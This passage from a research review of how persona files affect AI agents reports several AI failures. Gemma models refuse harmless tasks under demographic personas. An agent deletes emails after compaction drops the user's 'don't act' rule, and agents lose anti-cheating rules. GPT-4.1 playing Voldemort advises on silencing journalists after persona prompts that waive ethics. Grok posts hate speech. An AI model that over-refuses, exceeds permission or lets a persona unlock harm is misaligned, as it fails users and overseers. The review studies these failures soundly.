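  Answer with a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

Decision task
  There are 32 face-down cards. 31 of them earn 10 points each.
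  One costs 115 points and ends the game.
  Your goal is to score as many points as possible.
  How many cards do you turn over? Answer with a number from 0 to 32.
```

He runs both the item and the task many times, with and without the new line, each time in a fresh conversation. If the average answer to the item rises from 4 to 5 but Wren turns over 12 cards either way, then the line has changed only Wren's self-description, among the things he measured.

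Now say the number of cards rises from 12 to 20. Han and colleagues expected more self-regulation to mean less risk, as it does in people, so by their standard this is a change in the wrong direction. Yet the task asks for the highest score, and a disciplined player would work out how to get it. The bad card is equally likely to be in any of the 32 positions. If Wren turns over k cards, there is a chance of (32 − k)/32 of missing it and scoring 10k. Otherwise the bad card is the jth card turned, and the score is 10(j − 1) − 115. Averaging over all the positions gives

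```
expected score = k(200 − 5k) / 32

 8 cards:   8 × 160 / 32 = 40
12 cards:  12 × 140 / 32 = 52.5
20 cards:  20 × 100 / 32 = 62.5   (the maximum)
```

So turning over 20 cards is the disciplined choice in this game. If the bad card took away 235 points instead, the formula would be k(80 − 5k)/32, and the best number of cards would be 8. The same discipline would lead Wren to turn over 8 cards instead of 12. An experiment that averaged over both kinds of game could find almost no effect on the number of cards turned over, even though the persona had improved every decision.

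The card game is therefore weak evidence that the persona failed. The sycophancy test suits its persona better, since agreeable people tend to go along with others, but a compassionate character could reasonably refuse to change its answer about whether to let someone die. Both tasks also allowed only a number or a yes or no as an answer, so the model could not reason in character before it chose. A persona may have more influence when the model can reason first.

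### Questions about a particular act

In June 2026, largely the same team offered another explanation in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. The correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, so a trait rarely accounts for more than 4% of the variation in that behaviour. People's stated intentions to do a specific thing predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation.

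The researchers therefore added questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how intentions lead to actions. These cover a person's attitude to one act in one setting, the social pressure they feel about it, how much control they have over it, and whether they intend to do it. For example, the researchers ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five item might be about whether it is cautious in general.

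They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and an implicit association test, which measures stereotyping by how a model pairs words with social groups. For each task, the questions described one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The models answered either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

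The researchers also varied the model's system prompt. In one condition, the prompt was empty or held a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the researchers also varied the sampling settings. In the other, the prompt held one of 30 character descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people. The table gives the average correlation within a model between its answers and how well its behaviour matched the policy.

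| Task | Same conversation, no persona | Same conversation, personas | Separate conversations, no persona | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

When models without a persona answered the specific questions and did the tasks in the same conversation, their answers correlated with their behaviour at an average of 0.40 on the first three tasks, about as high as in people. The best Big Five trait correlated at 0.06 or 0.07 on each. In separate conversations, which are closer to how anyone would use such a test, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation across the four tasks.

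Personas made the models' answers more repeatable but did not restore the link between those answers and the models' behaviour. The correlation between stated intentions in the two kinds of conversation rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and for openness it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But if a model's answers did not predict its behaviour without a persona, they did not predict it with one either. In Claude Haiku 4.5, personas lowered the correlation between answers and behaviour from 0.65 to 0.40.

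### What the correlations can bear

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the Big Five traits don't predict behaviour at all in their design. But for all six pairings of a trait with honesty, sycophancy or the card game, the 95% interval includes a correlation of 0.1. They could easily have missed a weak link of the size often found in people, so their result doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

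The high correlations for specific questions also need caution. On every task but the card game, each model's results fall into two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mostly compares two averages. This probably explains the odd negative correlation for implicit bias. The researchers attribute it to training that teaches models to state unbiased intentions without removing the underlying associations. But if a model's stereotyping never changes, its behaviour will always match the "fast and intuitive" policy well and the "unbiased" policy badly. If it also endorses the unbiased policy more strongly, its answers and match scores will be negatively correlated, even though its answers had no bearing on its behaviour. When the researchers instead compared changes in the answers with changes in the raw stereotyping score, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16.

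Honesty has a related problem because no single measure covers both of its policies. One is about being well calibrated and the other about keeping confidence steady. Some of the 0.67 correlation may reflect that mismatch. The card game has the lowest of the three positive correlations, but also the soundest. Its results vary smoothly within each policy, and comparing changes in self-report with changes in behaviour raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.46. The 0.46 comes from models that still had the questions in context.

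The near-zero correlation means only that personas with stronger stated intentions to defer did not tend to defer more. The 30 personas may still have behaved differently from one another. The researchers chose the descriptions to differ as much as possible in wording, not in what they implied about risk or deference. The personas did not significantly widen the spread of stated intentions. In *The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, the personas named the trait outright, so the two studies complement each other.

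### Answering the questions changes the choice

In the same experiment, the questionnaires provide some of the clearest evidence that text can change how a model behaves, even though they never told the models how to act. These are the averages for models without a persona.

| What the model answered first, in the same conversation | Switched to the user's opinion | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
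| Nothing | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about judging independently, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring when unsure, or about seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| The Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |

After answering questions about independent judgement, the models almost stopped giving in to the user. After questions about seeking gains, they turned over more than twice as many cards. Kocielnik and colleagues describe this as priming, meaning that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Priming can't be the whole explanation, because even questions about deferring made the models defer less than usual, and so did the Big Five Inventory, which mentions neither policy. The study had no questionnaire on an irrelevant subject, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the content of the questions and how much from simply having answered a page of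 them.

A tester who asks Wren about its character and then sets it a task in the same chat is measuring the effect of the questions as well as the file, which can be badly misleading. Qwen3 235B's answers had a correlation of 0.72 with its behaviour when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, but −0.14 when they were in separate conversations.

### Is it only talk?

Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent groups, including guardedness and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 ordinary user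 requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 responses.

The correlation between how a model described itself and how people rated it averaged 0.09 across the five groups, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of LLM judges, so the raters were not just guessing. The correlation between self-description and human rating was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but the models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

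The study compares models without personas, so it doesn't measure what a file changes. It does make the choice of human traits a less likely explanation. It also casts doubt on a suggestion by Kocielnik and colleagues that self-reports could still help people choose between models. Only three of their own 15 comparisons between models were significant, and one of those was in the wrong direction.

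Contreras warns that an LLM judge may agree with a model's description of itself because both had similar training. For responsiveness, a broad group of helpful habits, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings.

Broad traits usually have only weak effects on particular acts, which explains part of the gap in *The Personality Illusion*. If a persona raised agreeableness by two standard deviations, and agreeableness affected sycophancy as strongly as a trait usually affects an act in people (0.20), sycophancy should rise by about 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 standard deviations. For a single score, a coefficient in the study's regression is roughly the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, so the observed effects ranged from about zero to 0.3. The largest is not far below what we would expect if the trait had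 really changed and affected behaviour as it does in people. The smallest is well below that, and the three forms of the persona should have had more similar effects if the model had taken on the trait itself.

Some results suggest that a persona can affect more than how a model talks about itself. The personas in THEATRON changed how models traded shares, though often not in the way the named trait would suggest, and on Moltbook, Oracle kept to its file's ban on questions. The repeatable answers and unchanged choices in the 2026 study fit the narrower view that a persona governs only how a model talks about itself. The difference seems to lie in how much the model has to infer. A ban on questions specifies the behaviour, while "agreeable" could mean giving way to a customer, comforting her, or politely telling her something she doesn't want to hear.

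If the baker wants Wren to stand firm when a customer insists that the almond tart is safe for a nut allergy, she should write that instruction in the file instead of calling Wren principled. She can then test the instruction in a fresh conversation by playing the customer, without first asking Wren how principled it is.

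## Identity, values and refusals

A customer who insists that the almond tart is safe is asking Wren to say something false and possibly dangerous. The default assistant would probably decline, but in some models a persona file can weaken that refusal. In tests from 2026, a two-sentence prompt made GPT-4.1 speak as a fictional villain and give harmful advice that it usually withholds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept responding as an assistant. Many other personas gave a model a new name and voice without noticeably increasing its harmful behaviour.

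### Personascope

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a test that measures separately how fully a model takes on a character and how far the character changes its conduct. They call it a work in progress. Each run covers one model, one persona and one way of inducing that persona. There are 30 items, each with its own prompts and rubric, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Some of the items feed two scores that run from 0 to 1:

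- Persona-adoption depth combines five measures of identity: how often the model says it is the character, how seldom it says it is an AI, how seldom it admits to playing a role, whether it stays in character when the tester asks it to step out, and whether the character or the assistant dominates when it describes how the two are related.
- Value drift combines six measures of conduct. Three concern harmful requests: whether the model refuses fewer of them, whether it engages with them in character, and whether it gives way during a nine-turn conversation. Two use open questions about power and morality, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The last checks whether the character claims knowledge it could not have, such as a wizard's command of Python.

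Berczi and colleagues tested four personas: Voldemort (the villain of the Harry Potter books), Stalin, Darth Vader and, as a harmless control, Marie Curie. They induced each one in GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using either a system prompt or examples in the context. In one version of the examples, a pair of tags in the prompt switched the persona on. For Voldemort and Stalin, they also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, with and without such tags. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

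| How the researchers induced the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with tags that switch the persona on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in the context refused and the other three gave advice, so a tester could have learned very little from the name alone about which versions would help.

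The system prompt affected the model at least as deeply as plain fine-tuning on every identity measure, for both Stalin and Voldemort, although fine-tuning produced more drift on a few measures. Berczi and colleagues found this surprising. The result covers only their own fine-tuned versions of these two characters, and a character that a developer has trained more thoroughly may hold up better under adversarial prompts.

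Most of the combinations they tried had high depth and low drift. Curie's low drift is unsurprising, since she has no harmful values to pass on. Two personas from outside the main experiment are more informative. Spiral, a mystical voice that a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for depth, yet the model refused all 40 harmful prompts. Thor, a self-described AI that "exposes threats to the AI community", had appeared by itself in models that the UK's AI Security Institute trained for a study of cheating on tasks. Berczi and colleagues brought it back with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor in all eight runs but returned to the assistant's manner under closer questioning (depth 0.51), and it also refused all 40 prompts. So a model may still refuse harmful requests when its persona file says that ethical constraints don't apply.

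### The name and the instruction to act on it

The most useful result for someone writing a SOUL.md is that GPT-4.1's drift fell from 0.64 to 0.18 when the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort.", though it still scored 0.85 for depth. Four wordings that also told it to play the part or answer as he would gave drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. The instruction to answer in character seems to carry the character's values into the model's choices, while the name mostly changes how the model introduces itself. The test covered only one character in one model, but the result agrees with the evidence that models act on a stated behaviour more reliably than on a label.

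The choice of model mattered at least as much as the wording. Under a system prompt, Llama scored 0.96 for depth and Claude Haiku 0.35. Claude seldom refused to answer the identity questions, but it usually still presented itself as an assistant. It scored 0.43 for identifying as Voldemort, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.95. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses such personas. That is plausible, but they compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than safety training.

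### How far to trust the scores

Most of the scores are based on eight samples per item. If a model stays in character eight times out of eight, its true rate could be anything from about 68% to 100%. GPT-4.1 was both the main model tested and the judge. When Claude Haiku rescored the four Voldemort versions, depth changed by no more than 0.01 and the system prompt's drift fell only from 0.64 to 0.58, so any bias by GPT-4.1 towards its own answers was small.

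The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. On one item, the researchers told the tag-trained Voldemort to step out of character and describe itself. It gave the answer they were looking for 80% of the time when asked a leading question, and never when asked an open one. Switching from leading to open questions also lowered two other measures, from 0.94 to 0.55 and from 0.95 to 0.45. The researchers now use the open versions for all their main scores, but a different set of open questions could easily give different numbers.

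The drift score is also narrow, because five of its six parts count only movement towards harm. A persona that made a model more honest or more respectful of tradition would score close to zero. "Little value drift" therefore means little extra willingness to do harm, and the model's other values could have changed a good deal.

One of the published examples, which Berczi and colleagues present as gradual erosion of a moral boundary, is also weaker evidence of that than it seems. Playing Voldemort, GPT-4.1 refused a request about dangerous chemicals on the third turn, then gave advice on suppressing the press by the ninth. But the two requests differ in severity, and the same version of Voldemort answered a very similar question about journalists with no earlier turns leading up to it.

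No combination had both high drift and low depth, which Berczi and colleagues take to mean that behaviour doesn't change unless the model adopts the identity. Their main experiment couldn't really test this, because every prompt in it supplied an identity.

### What the model treats as true and right

A model that answers as Voldemort may still represent his opinions as wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested for this gap between what a model says and what it represents as true, using factual claims with known answers. They gave models 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that each person would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light. They then scored each statement with a truth probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to separate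 true statements from false ones.

With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test. In its activations, however, the character's false beliefs were still close to other false statements on the same topics, and had shifted only slightly toward true ones. When the model asserted one of these beliefs, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama stood by the belief only 14.2% of the time, and it did so less often with just a prompt. For example, the model fine-tuned as Darwin withdrew its claim about the aether while staying in character, saying in Victorian style that he was no physicist.

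This same Llama scored 0.96 for depth in Personascope, so a model can evidently keep a character's name under pressure while dropping the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and their result is about facts. A similar probe for Stalin's morals would have to be trained on an agreed list of true and false values, and no such list exists.

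The nearest equivalent for morals is a questionnaire. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models with 100 personas and 30 questions from moral psychology, on subjects such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models answered each question ten times with a rating from 0 to 5. The paper's measure of susceptibility is the standard deviation of a question's average rating across personas. Its measure of robustness is one divided by the standard deviation of the ratings when the persona stays the same, so steadier ratings score higher.

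The Claude models were by far the steadiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of 108, meaning its ratings under a given persona varied by about 0.01 points, compared with 0.3 for the least steady models. But personas moved Claude's ratings about as far as other models', with a susceptibility of 0.75 in a range from 0.66 (GPT-4o mini) to 1.04 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). On average across all the models, one traditionalist persona raised the rating for authority from 2.6 to 4.6 and the rating for purity from 2.0 to 4.4.

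Costa and colleagues infer that later training makes a model's answers steady, and that the text from the first round of training determines how far a persona can move them. They didn't vary either kind of training, so this is a guess. The ratings are also the model's descriptions of itself, which may not match what it would choose.

### Seven personas and a false claim

*The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a model corrects or agrees with a user who confidently states something false. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Amazon's Nova Lite, which it describes as having lighter alignment training (the training that gives a model its values and refusals). It used seven conditions: no persona, one persona for each of the Big Five traits, and a Skeptic told to question assumptions and not take claims at face value. The table shows how often each model agreed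 with the false claim in 20 runs per condition.

| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Open | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 40% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Neurotic | 20% | 45% |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong alignment training sets a minimum standard of behaviour that no persona can push a model below. They propose measuring this effect by the gap between a model's best and worst conditions, and count a gap under ten points as safe. Claude's gap is 5 points and Nova's is 45.

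Twenty runs are too few to support much of this contrast. Claude's 15% is three answers out of 20, so its true rate could lie between about 3% and 38%. On Nova, the extraverted persona agreed with ten false claims and the control with six. A difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time. The Skeptic agreed with one, and a difference at least that large from the control would occur by chance 9% of the time. The paper reports half these values (0.17 and 0.046) because it uses one-sided tests.

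Zhang and colleagues reply that the pattern matters more than any single comparison. Nova performed worse with all five trait personas, and they put the probability of that happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. This calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all use the same 20 control runs. If those runs happened to go well, every persona would look harmful. Even if the control and the five personas were equally good, the control would come out best up to one time in six, or about 17%.

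The proposed measure has a similar fault. Suppose a model agrees with 15% of false claims whatever its persona, and each condition uses 20 fresh questions. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst of seven conditions, so the model would fail the ten-point test. Claude's gap was much smaller than chance would produce, so the conditions probably used the same questions, and Claude probably agreed with the same three false claims nearly every time. In that case, the study shows that these personas rarely changed Claude's answers on one set of 20 questions, which is useful but falls well short of a general guarantee.

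*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), a much larger study, found an effect in the opposite direction. It tested 13 small open models with 275 personas each and 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Nine of the models agreed more often when given more agreeable personas, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but they agreed less on average with a persona than as the plain assistant. Llama's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.05.

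Shah and colleagues' personas, unlike the other set, included confrontational critics, and agreeing with an opinion is less serious than agreeing with a falsehood. Their program also detected agreement by looking for stock phrases, so it may have missed agreement worded in a persona's own style, such as a pirate's. Still, their results make it hard to believe that personas generally increase sycophancy in lightly trained models. The results also cast doubt on Zhang and colleagues' surprising claim, based on three answers out of 20, that extraversion is more dangerous than agreeableness.

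The Skeptic's success is easier to accept, because its prompt describes the behaviour the test measures. Hu and colleagues' "safety monitor", which increased refusals of harmful requests in their PRISM study, probably worked for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest placing such an instruction underneath a user's chosen persona but haven't tested the combination.

### Does training set a floor?

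Claude resisted personas in both Personascope and the sycophancy study, so training very probably limits some of what a file can change. But the limit seems specific to certain behaviours in certain models, since Claude's moral ratings shifted as readily as other models' did.

The clearest evidence comes from *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 follow-up to Personascope. It compared seven models' answers with and without a one-line identity, such as "You are Claude". On six subjects that the Chinese government restricts, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 answered freely 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time as Claude. Qwen3 235B never answered freely, whatever identity it was given. Yet "You are Claude" made Qwen less likely to lie in five scenarios that offered a reward for lying. Qwen's persistent censorship also shows that behaviour fixed by training is not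 necessarily good.

In the lying scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 were honest almost every time, with or without the new name. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of runs with an empty system prompt and in 22% when given Claude's identity. Other assistant identities also lowered its lying rate, to between 20% and 40%, and a line containing only the date, with no identity, lowered it to 43%. Without these control prompts, the experimenters could easily have credited the whole improvement to Claude's name.

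Newer training doesn't always reduce a persona's influence. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 open models personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability, and asked them to do harmless tasks such as rating how offensive a text is. Llama 2 13B refused the offensiveness task in 87% of cases, and Llama 3.2 3B in 0.1%. But in Google's Gemma family, refusals rose from 0.2% in the first 7B model to 13.2% in Gemma 2 9B, almost entirely because of the personas. Refusals are also not a reliable sign of safer content. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), negative personas made all four tested models more toxic, while refusals rose in some and fell in others.

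Lu and colleagues conclude from their work on the Assistant Axis that later training ties a model only loosely to its default character. To test the floor idea, researchers would need to take a single model, stop its alignment training at several points, and try the same personas on each version. Until someone does this, calling a model "strongly aligned" mostly means that it resisted the personas.

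### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally added some outdated instructions. The instructions were active for 16 hours.

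xAI said it had run ablations (tests that leave out one part at a time) and identified three lines as responsible. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second said, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings the thread already had, including hate speech.

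None of the three lines mentions Hitler or any group of people, and an owner could put similar lines in a SOUL.md without much thought. OpenClaw's template also includes an instruction to have opinions, and Mirror, one of the agents on Moltbook, had instructions to match other people's tone. The second line looks the riskiest on a public site, because it lets whoever wrote the last post influence how the agent behaves.

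xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. Its ablations can't establish that. If the posts stopped when the lines were gone, the lines were necessary, but Grok's training may have been necessary too. Another model might have answered the same posts under the same lines with nothing worse than rudeness. Musk's own remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" could describe the model as easily as its instructions.

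Someone would have to give the same posts to Grok and to at least one other model, each with and without the three lines, and count the extremist replies to separate the two causes. xAI's statement includes no such counts, even for Grok. The replies that became famous were the worst ones, so we don't know what share of that day's output they made up. Comparing that day with the week before would not separate the causes either, because Musk had announced another update to Grok a few days earlier.

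A week later, xAI reported a related fault in its new model, Grok 4 (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and sometimes repeated it. When they asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI again responded by changing the prompt, and the changes included an instruction for Grok to rely on its own independent analysis.

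## How long the effect lasts

An instruction such as the one xAI gave Grok can lose its effect long before anyone deletes it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) scored how strongly models expressed a persona and found that the score fell by almost three-quarters over 28 messages. In Fraile Navarro (2026), *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, agents failed to act as their persona in 37 of 40 sessions because the software had stopped sending the persona text after the first turn. In both cases, a user would notice that the agent no longer sounds like its persona, but the causes and remedies differ.

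| How the effect ends | What happens to the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | It stays in the context, among more and more other text | Wren's six lines share the context with a week of orders |
| Pull from the conversation | It stays in the context, but the other messages suggest a different manner | After an afternoon of spreadsheets, Wren writes like a manual |
| Loss of the text | The harness summarises it away or fails to load it again | Wren introduces herself as Claude |
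| End of the session | The whole context disappears, and only saved files load again | A rule the baker typed into the chat is gone the next morning |

### Dilution

A toy version of attention shows how a file's influence could shrink without anyone touching it. The match between a query and a token's key gives that token a score. The model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that all the shares add up to 100%. Suppose a file has F tokens in a context of N, every file token scores s points higher than the rest, and all the other tokens score the same. The file's share of attention is then

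F·eˢ / (F·eˢ + N − F)

For a file of 500 tokens, this gives

```
2,000 tokens in all, no advantage        500 / 2,000                         = 25%
100,000 tokens in all, no advantage      500 / 100,000                       = 0.5%
100,000 tokens in all, advantage of 3    500 × 20.1 / (500 × 20.1 + 99,500)  = 9%
```

An advantage of 3 makes each file token count about 20 times as much as a token outside the file, but the file's share of attention still falls as the context grows. With that advantage, the file would hold 87% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens. To keep 25% at 100,000 tokens, it would need an advantage of about 4.2.

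Attention in real models is learned and very uneven, and training can teach parts of a model to pick out a system prompt however much text follows it. A small share of attention can also be enough, because a model needs very little information from an instruction like "Answer in French" to keep writing French. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect the effect to fade but can't predict how fast.

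### Personas over a hundred rounds

In an early measurement, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots an instruction each and let them talk to each other, as reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to attention decay over long exchanges. As a remedy, they proposed split-softmax, which reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt. It requires access to the model's internals, so users of closed models can't apply it.

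Those models are now very old, and when two chatbots talk, each one's drift can affect the other. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided the second problem by fixing the user's messages in advance. They gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, eight fictional characters to play, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, each described in the system prompt. Each model went through interviews, in which the user asked the character about itself, and task dialogues, in which the user made ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. Both kinds of dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds. The researchers cut every dialogue at ten points, from the very start to the end, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

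An LLM judge's scores for the models' style, knowledge of the character and consistency all fell, especially in the task dialogues. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers became less like the character's and more like those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, a program detected 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the models with a persona from those without one. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

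The task dialogues still caused more drift when the researchers adjusted for the number of tokens, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. The subject of the messages mattered as well as their length. An interview keeps prompting the model to answer as Lestat, and each reply in his voice adds text that supports the next one, while a request for shortbread does neither. This is a problem for Wren, whose work consists almost entirely of such requests.

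A harmful persona can wear off too. At first, the models refused fewer harmful requests in character than without a persona, but their refusals rose towards the usual level as the dialogue went on. Gemma, playing Lestat, gave advice on how to cause pain when asked at the start of an interview dialogue, but refused the same question after 102 rounds. In the interviews, the models also refused more and more harmless questions, so not every measure returned to the default.

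A model can also drift towards the style of the other party in a conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a recognisable style of its own. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The models were given a side to argue rather than a personality, so we don't know how much a persona file would have limited the drift.

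### Drift in long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared real coding sessions with meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure, to separate the effect of a session's content from that of its length. They copied a session's context at a chosen point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so that the question couldn't affect the session. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the default assistant's manner. When asked "What's your favorite programming language and why?", a model that said it had no preferences scored 3, and one that chose Python outright scored 0.

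In a session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real text than after the filler, averaged over the points tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B scored nearly the same after both.

The change usually came early and did not build up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already scored 0.68 lower at the first step, while Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference at step 5 and scored 0.68 lower at step 25. Dilution would more naturally cause a gradual decline, and it should also affect a model reading filler, unless filler attracts much less attention than real text. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect as the original, so the cause seems to be the kind of text the model has been reading rather than anything specific to its history.

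The size of the effect is much less certain. Over all 57 sessions in the collection, the main judge scored Claude Sonnet 5 about 0.17 lower after real text, but another of the five judges scored it 0.12 higher. The transcript that the 23 models read came from Claude, so the other companies' models may have been imitating Claude. The effect varies widely among newer models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 lower and GPT-6 only 0.01 lower.

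These models also had no persona file. Ding and colleagues measured how far a session moves a model from the default assistant character, so their results are useful evidence of how a conversation changes a model's behaviour, but a poor guide to how long the effect of a SOUL.md lasts. An owner whose SOUL.md asks for opinions might well prefer an agent that departs from that default by naming a favourite language.

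### What compaction removes

When a session nearly fills the context window, the harness has a model summarise it and then continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, did not reliably undo the drift that Ding and colleagues measured. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points, and the whole 95% interval (−0.07 to 0.02) lay within the margin of 0.08 that they had set in advance for no meaningful effect.

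Compaction does remove some instructions, depending on where they are. The harness normally sends the system prompt again, but a rule in the conversation survives only if the summary repeats it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically reloads most of the text that was loaded at the start of a session. It also reloads skill bodies, but cuts large ones short. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory is summarised with the conversation, and presumably returns in full only when the model next works with a file there. Anthropic recommends moving any rule that must last into the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder.

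In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can lose a rule given only in the chat when the chat is compacted into a summary. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to carry on, without giving it permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

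Across three broader sets of conversations, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such rules on average. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.4 mini's ranged from 6.7% in one setting to 98% in another. Summaries of shorter sessions kept more rules, which may be a reason to summarise earlier and more often.

But frequent compaction can itself remove instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Their programming experiment covered only two tasks, but they saw a similar pattern in real sessions between users and coding agents, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to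 leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

A user could easily miss this because the agent keeps working. Salle and colleagues found that the two models with million-token windows did about equally well on the tasks whether compaction came early or late. The agent can reread its code from the disk, but the prohibition on using the internet was written only in the conversation.

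Wang and colleagues had much better results when they used a separate program to collect the user's rules and add them to every summary. More than 90% of the rules then survived. An instruction file that the harness always reloads works in the same way, except that the user writes the rules down herself. If the baker types "Don't message a customer until I've said yes" into the chat, every later summary has to repeat it, whereas if she puts the line in SOUL.md, OpenClaw should send it again each time.

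### When the persona fails to reload

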